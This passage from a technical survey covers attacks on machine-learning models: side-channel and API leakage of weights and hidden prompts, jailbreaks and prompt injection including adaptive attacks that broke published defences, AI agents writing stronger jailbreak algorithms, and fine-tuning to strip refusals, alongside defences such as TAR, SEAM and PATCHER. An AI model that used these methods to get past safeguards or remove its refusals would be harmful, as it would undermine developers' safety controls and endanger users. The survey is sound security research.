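*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tested how far such attacks could go with perfect measurements by simulating noise-free traces from a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

Rounding is one reason the attack can fail to tell two weights apart. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and the running total is 812. If the next input is 0.3, a weight of 1.01 adds 0.303 and a weight of 1.02 adds 0.306, but the chip stores 812 both times, so no measurement of the total can distinguish them. The other reason is that a classifier discards information from layer to layer, so its deeper layers receive less of the varied input the attack needs. Ciphers, by contrast, make their intermediate values look as random as possible.

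Rounding also makes exact weights less important, because it removes many small errors before they reach the output. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the simulated attack produced a copy as accurate as the original. VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier, needed 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. With noise set to match the *BarraCUDA* measurements, over 12 million traces gave the correct value for only 34% of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and under 2% in the second.

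Designers can make the measurements even harder by shielding the chip, shuffling the order of the multiplications, or mixing random numbers into the computation so that the power use no longer follows the real values. Horvath and colleagues warn that such masking slows the model down, possibly too much for a car or drone.

### Combining leakage with mathematical extraction

An attacker can sometimes use the traces only to learn which neurons are active, then calculate the weights from the geometry of ReLU networks. When a model returns only labels, the attacker must work out which neuron causes each bend in the boundary between labels, and on which side of the bend that neuron is active. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, got both from electromagnetic measurements.

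The attack targeted an STM32 microcontroller, a cheap chip for embedded devices. Its ReLU function always takes the same time, which prevents timing attacks. But the function builds a 32-bit mask that is all 1s for a positive number and all 0s for a negative one, and a probe can easily pick up a difference of 32 bits. The team sorted the traces into two clusters without knowing beforehand which cluster meant "active". One trace gave the right cluster 85.9% of the time, and a majority vote over 13 traces would raise that to 99.9%.

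The attacker can then take two inputs that put a chosen neuron in different states and keep halving the distance between them to find a switching point that certainly belongs to that neuron. The signs also become easy to determine, because the same cluster means "active" for every neuron in the layer. A layer of 512 neurons therefore has two possible sign assignments instead of 2^512, and the wrong one makes the equations for the next layer inconsistent.

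The largest network the team copied had 1.7 million weights. The copy gave the same label as the original on 93.2% of 10,000 test photographs, after about 67 million queries. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the last layer, which the team had to approximate by training because it has no ReLU to measure. When they replaced the last layer in their copy of a smaller network with the original's, agreement rose from 88.4% to 99.6%.

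These results assume that the side channel never gives a wrong answer. Finding one switching point takes about 40 comparisons, and one mistake spoils it. At 85.9% accuracy, only 0.859^40, or 0.2%, of the points would be right. At 99.9%, about 96% would be right. But a first-layer neuron in the largest network has 3,072 inputs and needs about that many points, so about 120 would still be wrong. The thirteenfold repetition that gives 99.9% accuracy would also bring the total to nearly 900 million measurements. Coqueret and colleagues suggest ways to tolerate bad points but did not test them.

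Attacks without a side channel have caught up on the steps that a side channel makes easy. Chen and colleagues reduced the time to match 2,000 bends to their neurons from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Ito and colleagues' sign-recovery method also needs no side channel, though their complete attack has worked only on narrow networks. Leakage therefore seems to help mainly by letting attackers reach larger networks, rather than by enabling a step that would otherwise be impossible.

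### Interfaces that leak by design

A provider that returns more than plain text chooses its own leakage function. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal to let customers verify a provider's computations, specifies this function for services like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These services already return token counts, cache-hit counts and the timing of the streamed answer, among other things. The token counts include reasoning tokens, so customers learn how long the hidden reasoning was, but not what it contained.

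Output probabilities reveal much more, including the final layer, as the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models showed. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that even the order of the candidate tokens alone, without their probabilities, is enough to recover the final layer approximately. A provider can prevent this by ranking only the top few candidates.

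Some services return only the chosen token but let customers add a bias to the scores of particular tokens. In exact arithmetic, customers could learn only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the output. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the scores themselves by exploiting rounding.

With three significant digits, for example, numbers below 10 are 0.01 apart and numbers from 10 upwards are 0.1 apart. If 1 is added to scores of 9.00 and 9.04, both round to 10.0 and tie, but scores of 5.00 and 5.04 stay distinct. Whether a tie appears therefore depends on how large the scores are. With 32-bit numbers and a known range of possible scores, the method recovers a pair exactly in at most 52 queries. It worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for serving models.

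A model's output probabilities can expose secrets other than its weights. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to recover a hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company places before each user's message. If the service reports only the top token's probability, the attacker can raise another token's bias until that token becomes the top one. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities, and a binary search over a range of 100 finds it to within about 0.0001 in twenty steps.

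Access to internal activations, the numbers passed between layers, would reveal even more. A customer who could see both the input and the output of a linear step could solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. For instance, a neuron that turns the input (1, 0) into 2 and (0, 1) into 3 has weights 2 and 3. Solving for the weights of a step with 1,024 inputs takes 1,024 independent examples. A provider that wants to let outsiders study a model's internals can avoid exposing the weights this way by returning summaries, or activations from a few widely separated layers.

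Hosted fine-tuning gives customers a different power, a limited ability to modify the model. They can change its behaviour only through training examples, and cannot edit chosen weights directly or use a training method the provider does not offer.

The provider also keeps the modified weights, so the customer cannot compare them with the originals, merge them with another model or run them on a private machine. The provider can screen the examples, test the new model before serving it, keep its filters in place, log the model's use and delete it. How well these controls work depends on what the provider can recognise as harmful. None of them apply to someone who downloads the weights.

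Fine-tuning can also leak information. Training programs usually report a loss. For a language model, this is normally the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A loss of 0.69 on a one-token answer means p was about one half. A service that reports the loss for each example therefore reveals probabilities for text the customer chooses, even if its ordinary interface hides them.

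| Interface | What the customer gains | What the provider withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Samples of behaviour | Probabilities, activations and weights |
| Output probabilities | The final layer, up to a linear map, if the interface reveals enough of them | All earlier layers |
| Internal activations | The weights of any linear step exposed at both ends | Steps between the layers it shows |
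| Hosted fine-tuning | Changes in behaviour through chosen examples | Original and modified weights |

In every row, the provider can still record requests and refuse service, whereas an attacker using a probe on their own device faces no such limit.

### Small chips and data centres

The physical attacks that recovered many weights all targeted small embedded hardware. *Kraken* comes closest to an attack on a large language model, with an experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, running on an RTX 4090 consumer graphics card. The team placed an antenna 100 centimetres from the card, behind glass, and recorded two million traces.

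Horvath and colleagues assumed that they already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth in each of three matrices. Out of 5,106 candidates, the true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They say that exploiting this is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop the leak at the distance they tested. But they also note that many companies adapt an open-weight model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief would need only those.

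Coarser facts about a model are easier to get. *Energon* (2025) reports identifying a language model's family with 95% accuracy from a graphics processor's power use and heat. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who shared a server with a model recovered the sizes of its hidden layers.

For data-centre processors, *BarraCUDA* only conjectures that an attacker could use several probes at once. The method also requires the attacker to know the inputs. In *Kraken*'s leakage tests, each batch held copies of a single input, while a commercial service may process many strangers' requests together. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also found that the number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96 layers.

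Anyone holding a probe over a data-centre chip for days would need to be inside the building, where copying the weight file might be easier. The weights that outsiders have demonstrably taken from large commercial models came through the interface and amount to a final layer. Physical leakage is a more immediate concern for companies that sell products containing small private models, because every buyer can open the case.

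## Inputs crafted to make a model fail

An attacker can make a model fail without copying it, by giving it crafted inputs, also called adversarial inputs. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it "dog". The two main kinds used against language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task.

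All of these attacks try to solve the same optimisation problem:

find an x in S that makes L(f(x), t) as large as possible

Here f is the model, t is the correct answer, S is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from t. For the cat photograph, S might contain every image that differs from the original by at most 1% in each pixel. Without such a limit, the attacker could submit a picture of a dog. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead sets t to that answer and minimizes the loss.

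The inputs that solve this problem are the same whatever the attacker's access. Access only affects how hard they are to find.

### The price of a gradient

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph scores 0.5. Changing one pixel value by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.0002. But if an attacker changes every value by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 0.61 and the label changes. To do this, the attacker only needs to know which direction lowers the score for each value.

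The gradient contains this information. For each input coordinate, it gives a number for how fast the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Anyone who holds a network's weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass, which works through the network from output to input and takes about as long as a few ordinary runs. Developers use the same calculation to adjust the weights during training. An attacker uses it to change the input slightly, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

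An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising one coordinate by a small amount h and measuring how much the loss changes:

[L(with coordinate i raised by h) − L(original)] / h

Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes d + 1 queries for an input with d coordinates. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so an attack with 100 steps would need about 15 million queries, while an attacker with the weights would need 100 backward passes. The estimate also requires gray-box access, because the attacker has to see scores or probabilities. If the service returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't change the output, and the attacker has to search near the point where the label flips.

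Practical query attacks use far fewer queries because they do not need an accurate gradient. The attacker can try a random change and keep it if the loss moves the right way. Changing pixels in blocks of 16 by 16 also helps, because it reduces the same photograph to 588 coordinates. The attacker can stop at the first input that works, which is usually far from the worst possible input for the model. Of 11 query attacks on classifiers that Grosse and colleagues tabulated, ten needed at most about 1,000 queries in their best case.

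Their survey of practitioners also suggests that outsiders could mount a white-box attack on 4.1% of the systems and a black-box attack on 34.6%. Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit.

### Searching through text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but changing the token "cat" means replacing it with a different token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

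In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the weights to narrow this search. It looks for added text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen. The loss is the same −ln(p) as in fine-tuning, but summed over the tokens of that opening instead of averaged. If the opening has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 3.0.

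The gradient predicts which token replacements should lower the loss, but it is often wrong because it describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model on them and keeps the best. Finding one short string takes about 256,000 runs of the model, based on figures for the original method in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommends other methods.

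Gradient attacks have improved since then, partly because AI systems now design them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them write better ones. The targets included GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. The best new algorithm got 80% of the harmful test requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm.

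The agents also developed algorithms on small, unrelated models, using random strings as the desired output. One of these algorithms then succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier algorithm had succeeded in 82% of tests. Each attack still needed the target model's weights. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published ideas, so the agents did much worse without the library.

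### From open models to closed ones

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can compute an attack on an open-weight model, called the surrogate, and try it on the closed model. An attack transfers if it works on both.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks that compute the same function in different ways to explain why this is possible. The first turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and outputs their weighted sum, w·φ(x). The second multiplies the internal numbers by an invertible matrix and undoes this in its last step. Since the outputs always match, altering an input has the same effect on both networks' outputs.

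An attack that changes the internal numbers directly can affect the two networks differently. Adding a change δ to these numbers shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the matrix that undoes the mixing. With w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), the first output rises by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1) and the second output does not change. For a random rotation of 4,096 internal numbers, the second output moves on average about 1.2% as far as the first, and is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.

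The team found the same pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Images altered to fool one classifier often fooled the others, while altered internal values rarely did. But two separately developed language models only approximately compute the same function, so the proof cannot predict how often attacks will transfer between them. An older explanation for why attacks transfer, reviewed in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), is that different models tend to learn the same fragile patterns from their data.

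Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how well 10,329 jailbreak prompts transferred among 20 open-weight models. Prompts transferred better when they worked more reliably on the surrogate and when the two models were more similar. Models counted as similar if they represented the same harmless prompts as close to each other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no very similar pair had weak transfer. Training the surrogate to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions made attacks transfer better, so an attacker can improve a surrogate while sending the target only harmless questions.

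The most exposed private models are probably those that companies build by fine-tuning a published one. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks computed on a published model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks computed on unrelated models did. The attacker in their scenario never queries the private model before the attack. However, fine-tuning can also prevent nearly all transfer. *Snare* (2026) reports almost none in either direction between a model and a version fine-tuned to resist this kind of attack.

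### How well attacks transfer to recent models

Text found with gradients transfers poorly to recent closed models. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), one such string, computed on a small open model, worked 82% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred GCG attacks succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5. The best method in that comparison succeeded 47% and 19% of the time, respectively.

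Attacks written in ordinary language transfer between models better than strings found by gradients. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes 40 attacks that an automated search developed against one open model. Replayed unchanged on closed OpenAI and Google models, they drew harmful content 76.7% of the time, and content with the highest harm rating 22.5% of the time. One likely reason is that gradient-found strings exploit quirks of the surrogate model's weights, while plausible situations described in plain words exploit something many models learn.

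The choice of surrogate also matters, and the easiest model to break is a poor choice. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but the reverse was much less common. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that the attacks most successful on closed models were those that had succeeded against the more resistant open models.

Even natural wording can lose some of its effect on a different model. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes a test that used an open model with 8 billion weights to write text meant to raise a camera's position in an AI-generated ranking. The average position was 3.37 when that model did the ranking and about the same with three other open models, but it fell to 5.76 with GPT-5.1.

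Altered images currently transfer better than text found with gradients. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, up from 45.2% for the best earlier method. The attacks aimed to make each model mistake one picture for another rather than to obtain harmful help, so the success rate provides little evidence about how well the models' refusals withstand attacks.

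Shared components may explain much of this success. Many models that accept images use CLIP, or a network like it, to turn a picture into numbers for the language model. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports that an attack that succeeded about 82% of the time on CLIP succeeded about 39% of the time on a differently built image network. Using more than one surrogate also helped. Attacks computed on a single open model fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, compared with 41% for attacks computed on two models together.

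Newer models are often, but not always, harder to fool. One image-and-text attack in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) succeeded 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 successors. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that attacks transferred strongly across successive versions of Claude, and warns that an update does not guarantee better resistance.

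### Practising in private

Having the weights also helps an attacker in ways unrelated to gradients. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries, and a provider bans any account after 20 flagged requests. Each account then has about a 2% chance of success, and every failure gives the provider an example to learn from. Someone who runs the same model on their own computer faces neither problem and can keep trying until the attack works.

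A provider's monitoring matters most against attacks that need many attempts. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that beat filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, at a cost of about $330 and $210 respectively. It took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and 800,000 against OpenAI's, from accounts exempt from bans. The institute expects that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. The main obstacle for a real attacker would therefore have been the provider's monitoring, since the queries were cheap.

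An attacker with the weights can also measure how reliable an attack is before using it. If it works in 990 of 1,000 private trials, it will very probably work the first time against a company that runs the same model with the same settings. The company's own filters and hidden instructions may still stop it, because they are not part of the weights the attacker tested. An attacker who relies on transfer from a surrogate model can be much less certain, because success on the surrogate may not predict success on the target.

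### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A defence is secure only if no input in the allowed set defeats it. Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which covers a tiny part of that set. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and searches for an input that defeats it. A fair test assumes that this attacker knows how the defence works, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

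In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding progress), automated search and a human competition. The table shows the results of the automated attacks. For the detectors and the first two defences in the last group, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

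| Defence | How it works | What the attack used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Protective text added to the prompt | Weights | 96% |
| RPO | Same | Output probabilities | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on known attacks | Output probabilities | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test of whether the input diverts a model | Output probabilities | Over 80% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Detector's confidence score | 90–94% |
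| PIGuard | Separate detector | Detector's confidence score | 71% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating the trusted instructions | Visible output and actions | 99% and 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | Visible output and actions | 96% |
| MELON | Second run with a dummy task, to expose planted instructions | Visible output and actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

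The team used gradients against only one defence, and the attack without gradients did slightly better against it. White-box access was therefore unnecessary. But automated attacks broke eight of the defences using output probabilities or a detector's confidence score, which a service that returns only text would hide. Those attacks were gray-box in cryptographic terms, although Nasr and colleagues class access to output probabilities as a form of black-box access.

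In the MELON result, telling the attacker how the defence worked raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, even though the attack used no gradients. A developer who kept the weights secret but published a description of the defence would therefore still have helped the attacker considerably.

A fixed test can make a model look more secure than it is. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every attempt that used a standard prompt-injection template, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. The search was limited to 800 queries per case, so an attacker with more queries might have succeeded more often.

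### How much the weights add

People can do even better than the automated search. More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the AI agent's reasoning and actions but had no access to its weights. At least one contestant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

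The opposite was true for images. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple gradient algorithms broke defences for image classifiers far more reliably than any person could. People cannot easily see which of 150,000 tiny pixel changes will matter, but they are good at inventing misleading stories. Access to the weights therefore gives an attacker a larger advantage with images than with text.

There are few direct comparisons of attacks on the same language model with and without its weights. The two RPO results are the cleanest, but they involve a single defence and the 2023 gradient method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, attacks succeeded 100% of the time with gradients in *Claudini* and 96% without them in tests by Nasr and colleagues, but the tasks were quite different. The gradient attack only had to make the model output one particular word, while the search had to make an agent carry out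 a harmful action.

For closed models, the nearest comparison is between attacks developed with another model's gradients and attacks that query the target directly. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, two automated query methods succeeded 41% and 43% of the time on GPT-4.1, compared with 31% for transferred GCG. Neither approach succeeded on GPT-5. Comparisons between papers are less reliable because researchers allow their attacks different numbers of queries and different amounts of help from other models, as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out.

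Attackers can still break some leading closed models cheaply with queries alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of known techniques in July 2026 to find universal jailbreaks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Finding one by combining techniques at random cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini.

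The same tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so this large, fixed test cannot rule out that a determined attacker using them would succeed. The team recommends that developers layer their safeguards, for instance with separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, because one layer can cover gaps in another.

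Keeping a language model's weights secret gives limited protection against crafted inputs. It forces attackers to test their inputs where the provider can watch them, but the provider loses this advantage once the weights are public. Someone who has the weights may not need a crafted input, since they can change the model itself.

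## Removing safeguards by changing the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and a short run of training on harmful examples usually stops it from refusing harmful requests. Researchers call this tampering, a term that also covers editing the weights directly and changing the values the model computes as it runs. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can attempt a weaker version of this attack, but the provider sees their training examples and keeps the altered model.

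### An attack that ciphers do not face

An attacker has no use for an altered cipher but may want an altered model. A security game for tampering therefore ends with the attacker producing new weights, which must then pass two tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, count an attack as successful if the altered model scores above one threshold on the forbidden skill and above another on ordinary tasks.

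The second test is needed because removing a model's refusals can easily damage its abilities, leaving it willing to help but not able to help much. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful version of one model and ignored everything else. That model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

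Most safeguards are trained refusals. A language model learns from text that includes some dangerous material, and its developer later trains it to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights.

As a simplified model of this, suppose the model works out an answer to every question and then withholds it with probability r, which safety training has raised close to 1 for harmful requests. The attacker only has to lower r. The model may use billions of weights to work out the answer, but the attacker doesn't need to change those. In a real model no single number corresponds to r, but the change needed is still small. Ten harmful examples can be enough, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless data made models more willing to help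 with harmful requests.

If the model never learned the answer, lowering r reveals nothing. The attacker then has to find the missing knowledge, turn it into training data and pay for the computing to train the model on it.

Some developers try to get the same result more cheaply through unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget a subject. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. One unlearned model scored 20% at release, as if it knew nothing about the subject. It passed 60% after about 20 training steps, each a single update of the weights. The ordinary version of the model, which started at 48%, needed 10 steps to pass 60%, so unlearning had evidently left most of the knowledge in place.

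### Tamper resistance as a cost

Nobody knows how to publish weights that others cannot retrain, so researchers describe resistance as a price:

resistance = the lowest cost of any attack after which loss on the attack examples ≤ ε and general ability ≥ u

The effort required can be measured in computing, data or training steps. The two thresholds, ε and u, are stated here as values of a loss, where a low loss means the model has learned the harmful answers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps until the expected loss first reaches ε.

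Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and its loss on the attack examples is ½(θ − 1)². The attacker wants to reduce the loss from 0.5 to below 0.01. Each training step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between θ and 1, and the attacker chooses the fraction. The attack takes 19 steps if the fraction is 0.1, three if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. The model's resistance is therefore one step, though a developer who tested only a fraction of 0.1 might conclude that the model resists 18 steps of tampering.

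For the same reason, an experiment can only set an upper limit on resistance. A failed attack proves little because a better one may exist, and guaranteeing a minimum would require a proof that covers every attack. This seems to matter in practice. According to figures that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred.

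The attacker's alternatives also limit how much protection any defence against tampering can provide. An attacker has no reason to spend more on tampering with a model than it would cost to get the same capability elsewhere, by training a new model, distilling a closed one or downloading a different open one.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. Ordinary safety training minimises a safety loss S(θ), which is low when the model prefers refusals to harmful answers. TAR minimises the safety loss that remains after an attack. In the notation of Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simplified a little, the objective is:

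average over simulated attacks of S(attack(θ)) + λ·G(θ)

In each round, the developer copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how readily the damaged copy still refuses. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next damaged copy refuses more readily. The term G(θ) penalises worse predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's internal activations on that text, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

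Self-destructing defences such as SEAM let the attack proceed but try to make it ruin the model. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the harmful loss. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on harmless tasks by

−(step size) × (harmful gradient · harmless gradient)

Suppose the harmful gradient is (3, 0), the harmless one is (−2, 0) and the step size is 0.1. A training step against the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by 0.9 and raises the harmless loss by 0.6, so the model loses general ability as it learns to do harm. SEAM trains the model to behave this way by minimising the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. It also trains the model to refuse and directly makes harmful answers less likely.

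Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defences and found that all of them follow one of these two strategies and share a weakness. The developer has to choose a defence before release, based on a limited picture of the attacker, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. When Kuo and colleagues trained models with TAR, for example, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps. Similarly, SEAM's gradients are opposed at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed after a few hundred steps of training have changed those weights.

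### How the defences held up

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences to four open-weight models, then attacked the models with further training at three speeds, without adapting the attack to any defence. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

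The attacker did not succeed in every one of these runs. In several, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is what a self-destructing defence is meant to achieve. One defence, VAA, also kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, though a developer probably could not have known in advance which model that would be.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues searched more widely, running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models carried published defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-ability score by no more than 10%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74. The team also ran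 smaller trials on two larger models, one of which, Llama 3 70B, reached 0.93.

TAR lowered the worst case for one Llama model by 0.12, but it also lowered the score on the general-ability test before any attack, from about 45% for the undefended model to about 18%. Some of the drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit applied to this reduced score.

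Defences did better when the team made the attack much weaker by using few training steps and mostly harmless data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be useful against accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes a model for customer service and unintentionally erodes its refusals.

Kuo and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune. They attacked models defended with TAR or SEAM using two well-known methods that need little compute and no training. Before the attacks, these models usually gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Under attack, they did so for 16% to 96% of requests, depending on the model, the defence and the test. Models with SEAM were almost as vulnerable as models with no defence. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the more effective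 method succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests with SEAM and 85% to 97% without it.

TAR did better on the same model, at 26% on one test and 62% on another. For a third test, the paper gives conflicting figures of 33% and 77%. These rates favor the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58%, 84% and 8% on the three tests.

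These results occur because TAR and SEAM make refusals harder to train away but don't remove the knowledge that the model refuses to share. That knowledge is still in the weights, and attackers can also reach it by methods other than training.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* proposes a stronger simulated attack. TAR has to run a new attack for every update of the defence, which makes long attacks too expensive to simulate. The new method, PATCHER, runs one long attack and records the total change it makes to the weights, δ. It then trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

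α·S(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·S(θ)

Here α sets the balance between the two. PATCHER reuses each δ for many updates before computing a new one. For each of three standard tests, the table gives the share of harmful requests that a model with 1.5 billion weights answered after an attacker fine-tuned it.

| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
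| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

In three comparisons, PATCHER cut attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to the next-best method. That method was ordinary safety training each time, so the three earlier defences did worse than ordinary safety training. PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attacker used a different set of harmful examples. Attacks on it then succeeded 71.4% of the time on AdvBench, against 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The paper's analysis also ties the quality of the defence to the gap between the number of steps the developer simulates and the number the attacker takes, which the attacker chooses after the developer has finished.

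### Slowing down the attacker's training

A developer could try to make a model slow to train on anything. This is possible because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but a training step changes the product a·b by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

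The same step therefore moves the second version about fifty times as far, so the attacker is likely to overshoot and break the model. Taking steps fifty times smaller prevents this, but it also makes the rest of the network learn fifty times more slowly.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It multiplies parts of a few layers by a very large number and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. If the multiplier is large enough, the only safe training steps are too small to have any effect in the computer's arithmetic. At every training speed tested with a multiplier of 10,000, a Llama model that had unlearned the biology broke down before it could relearn it. The model's general ability at release was almost unchanged.

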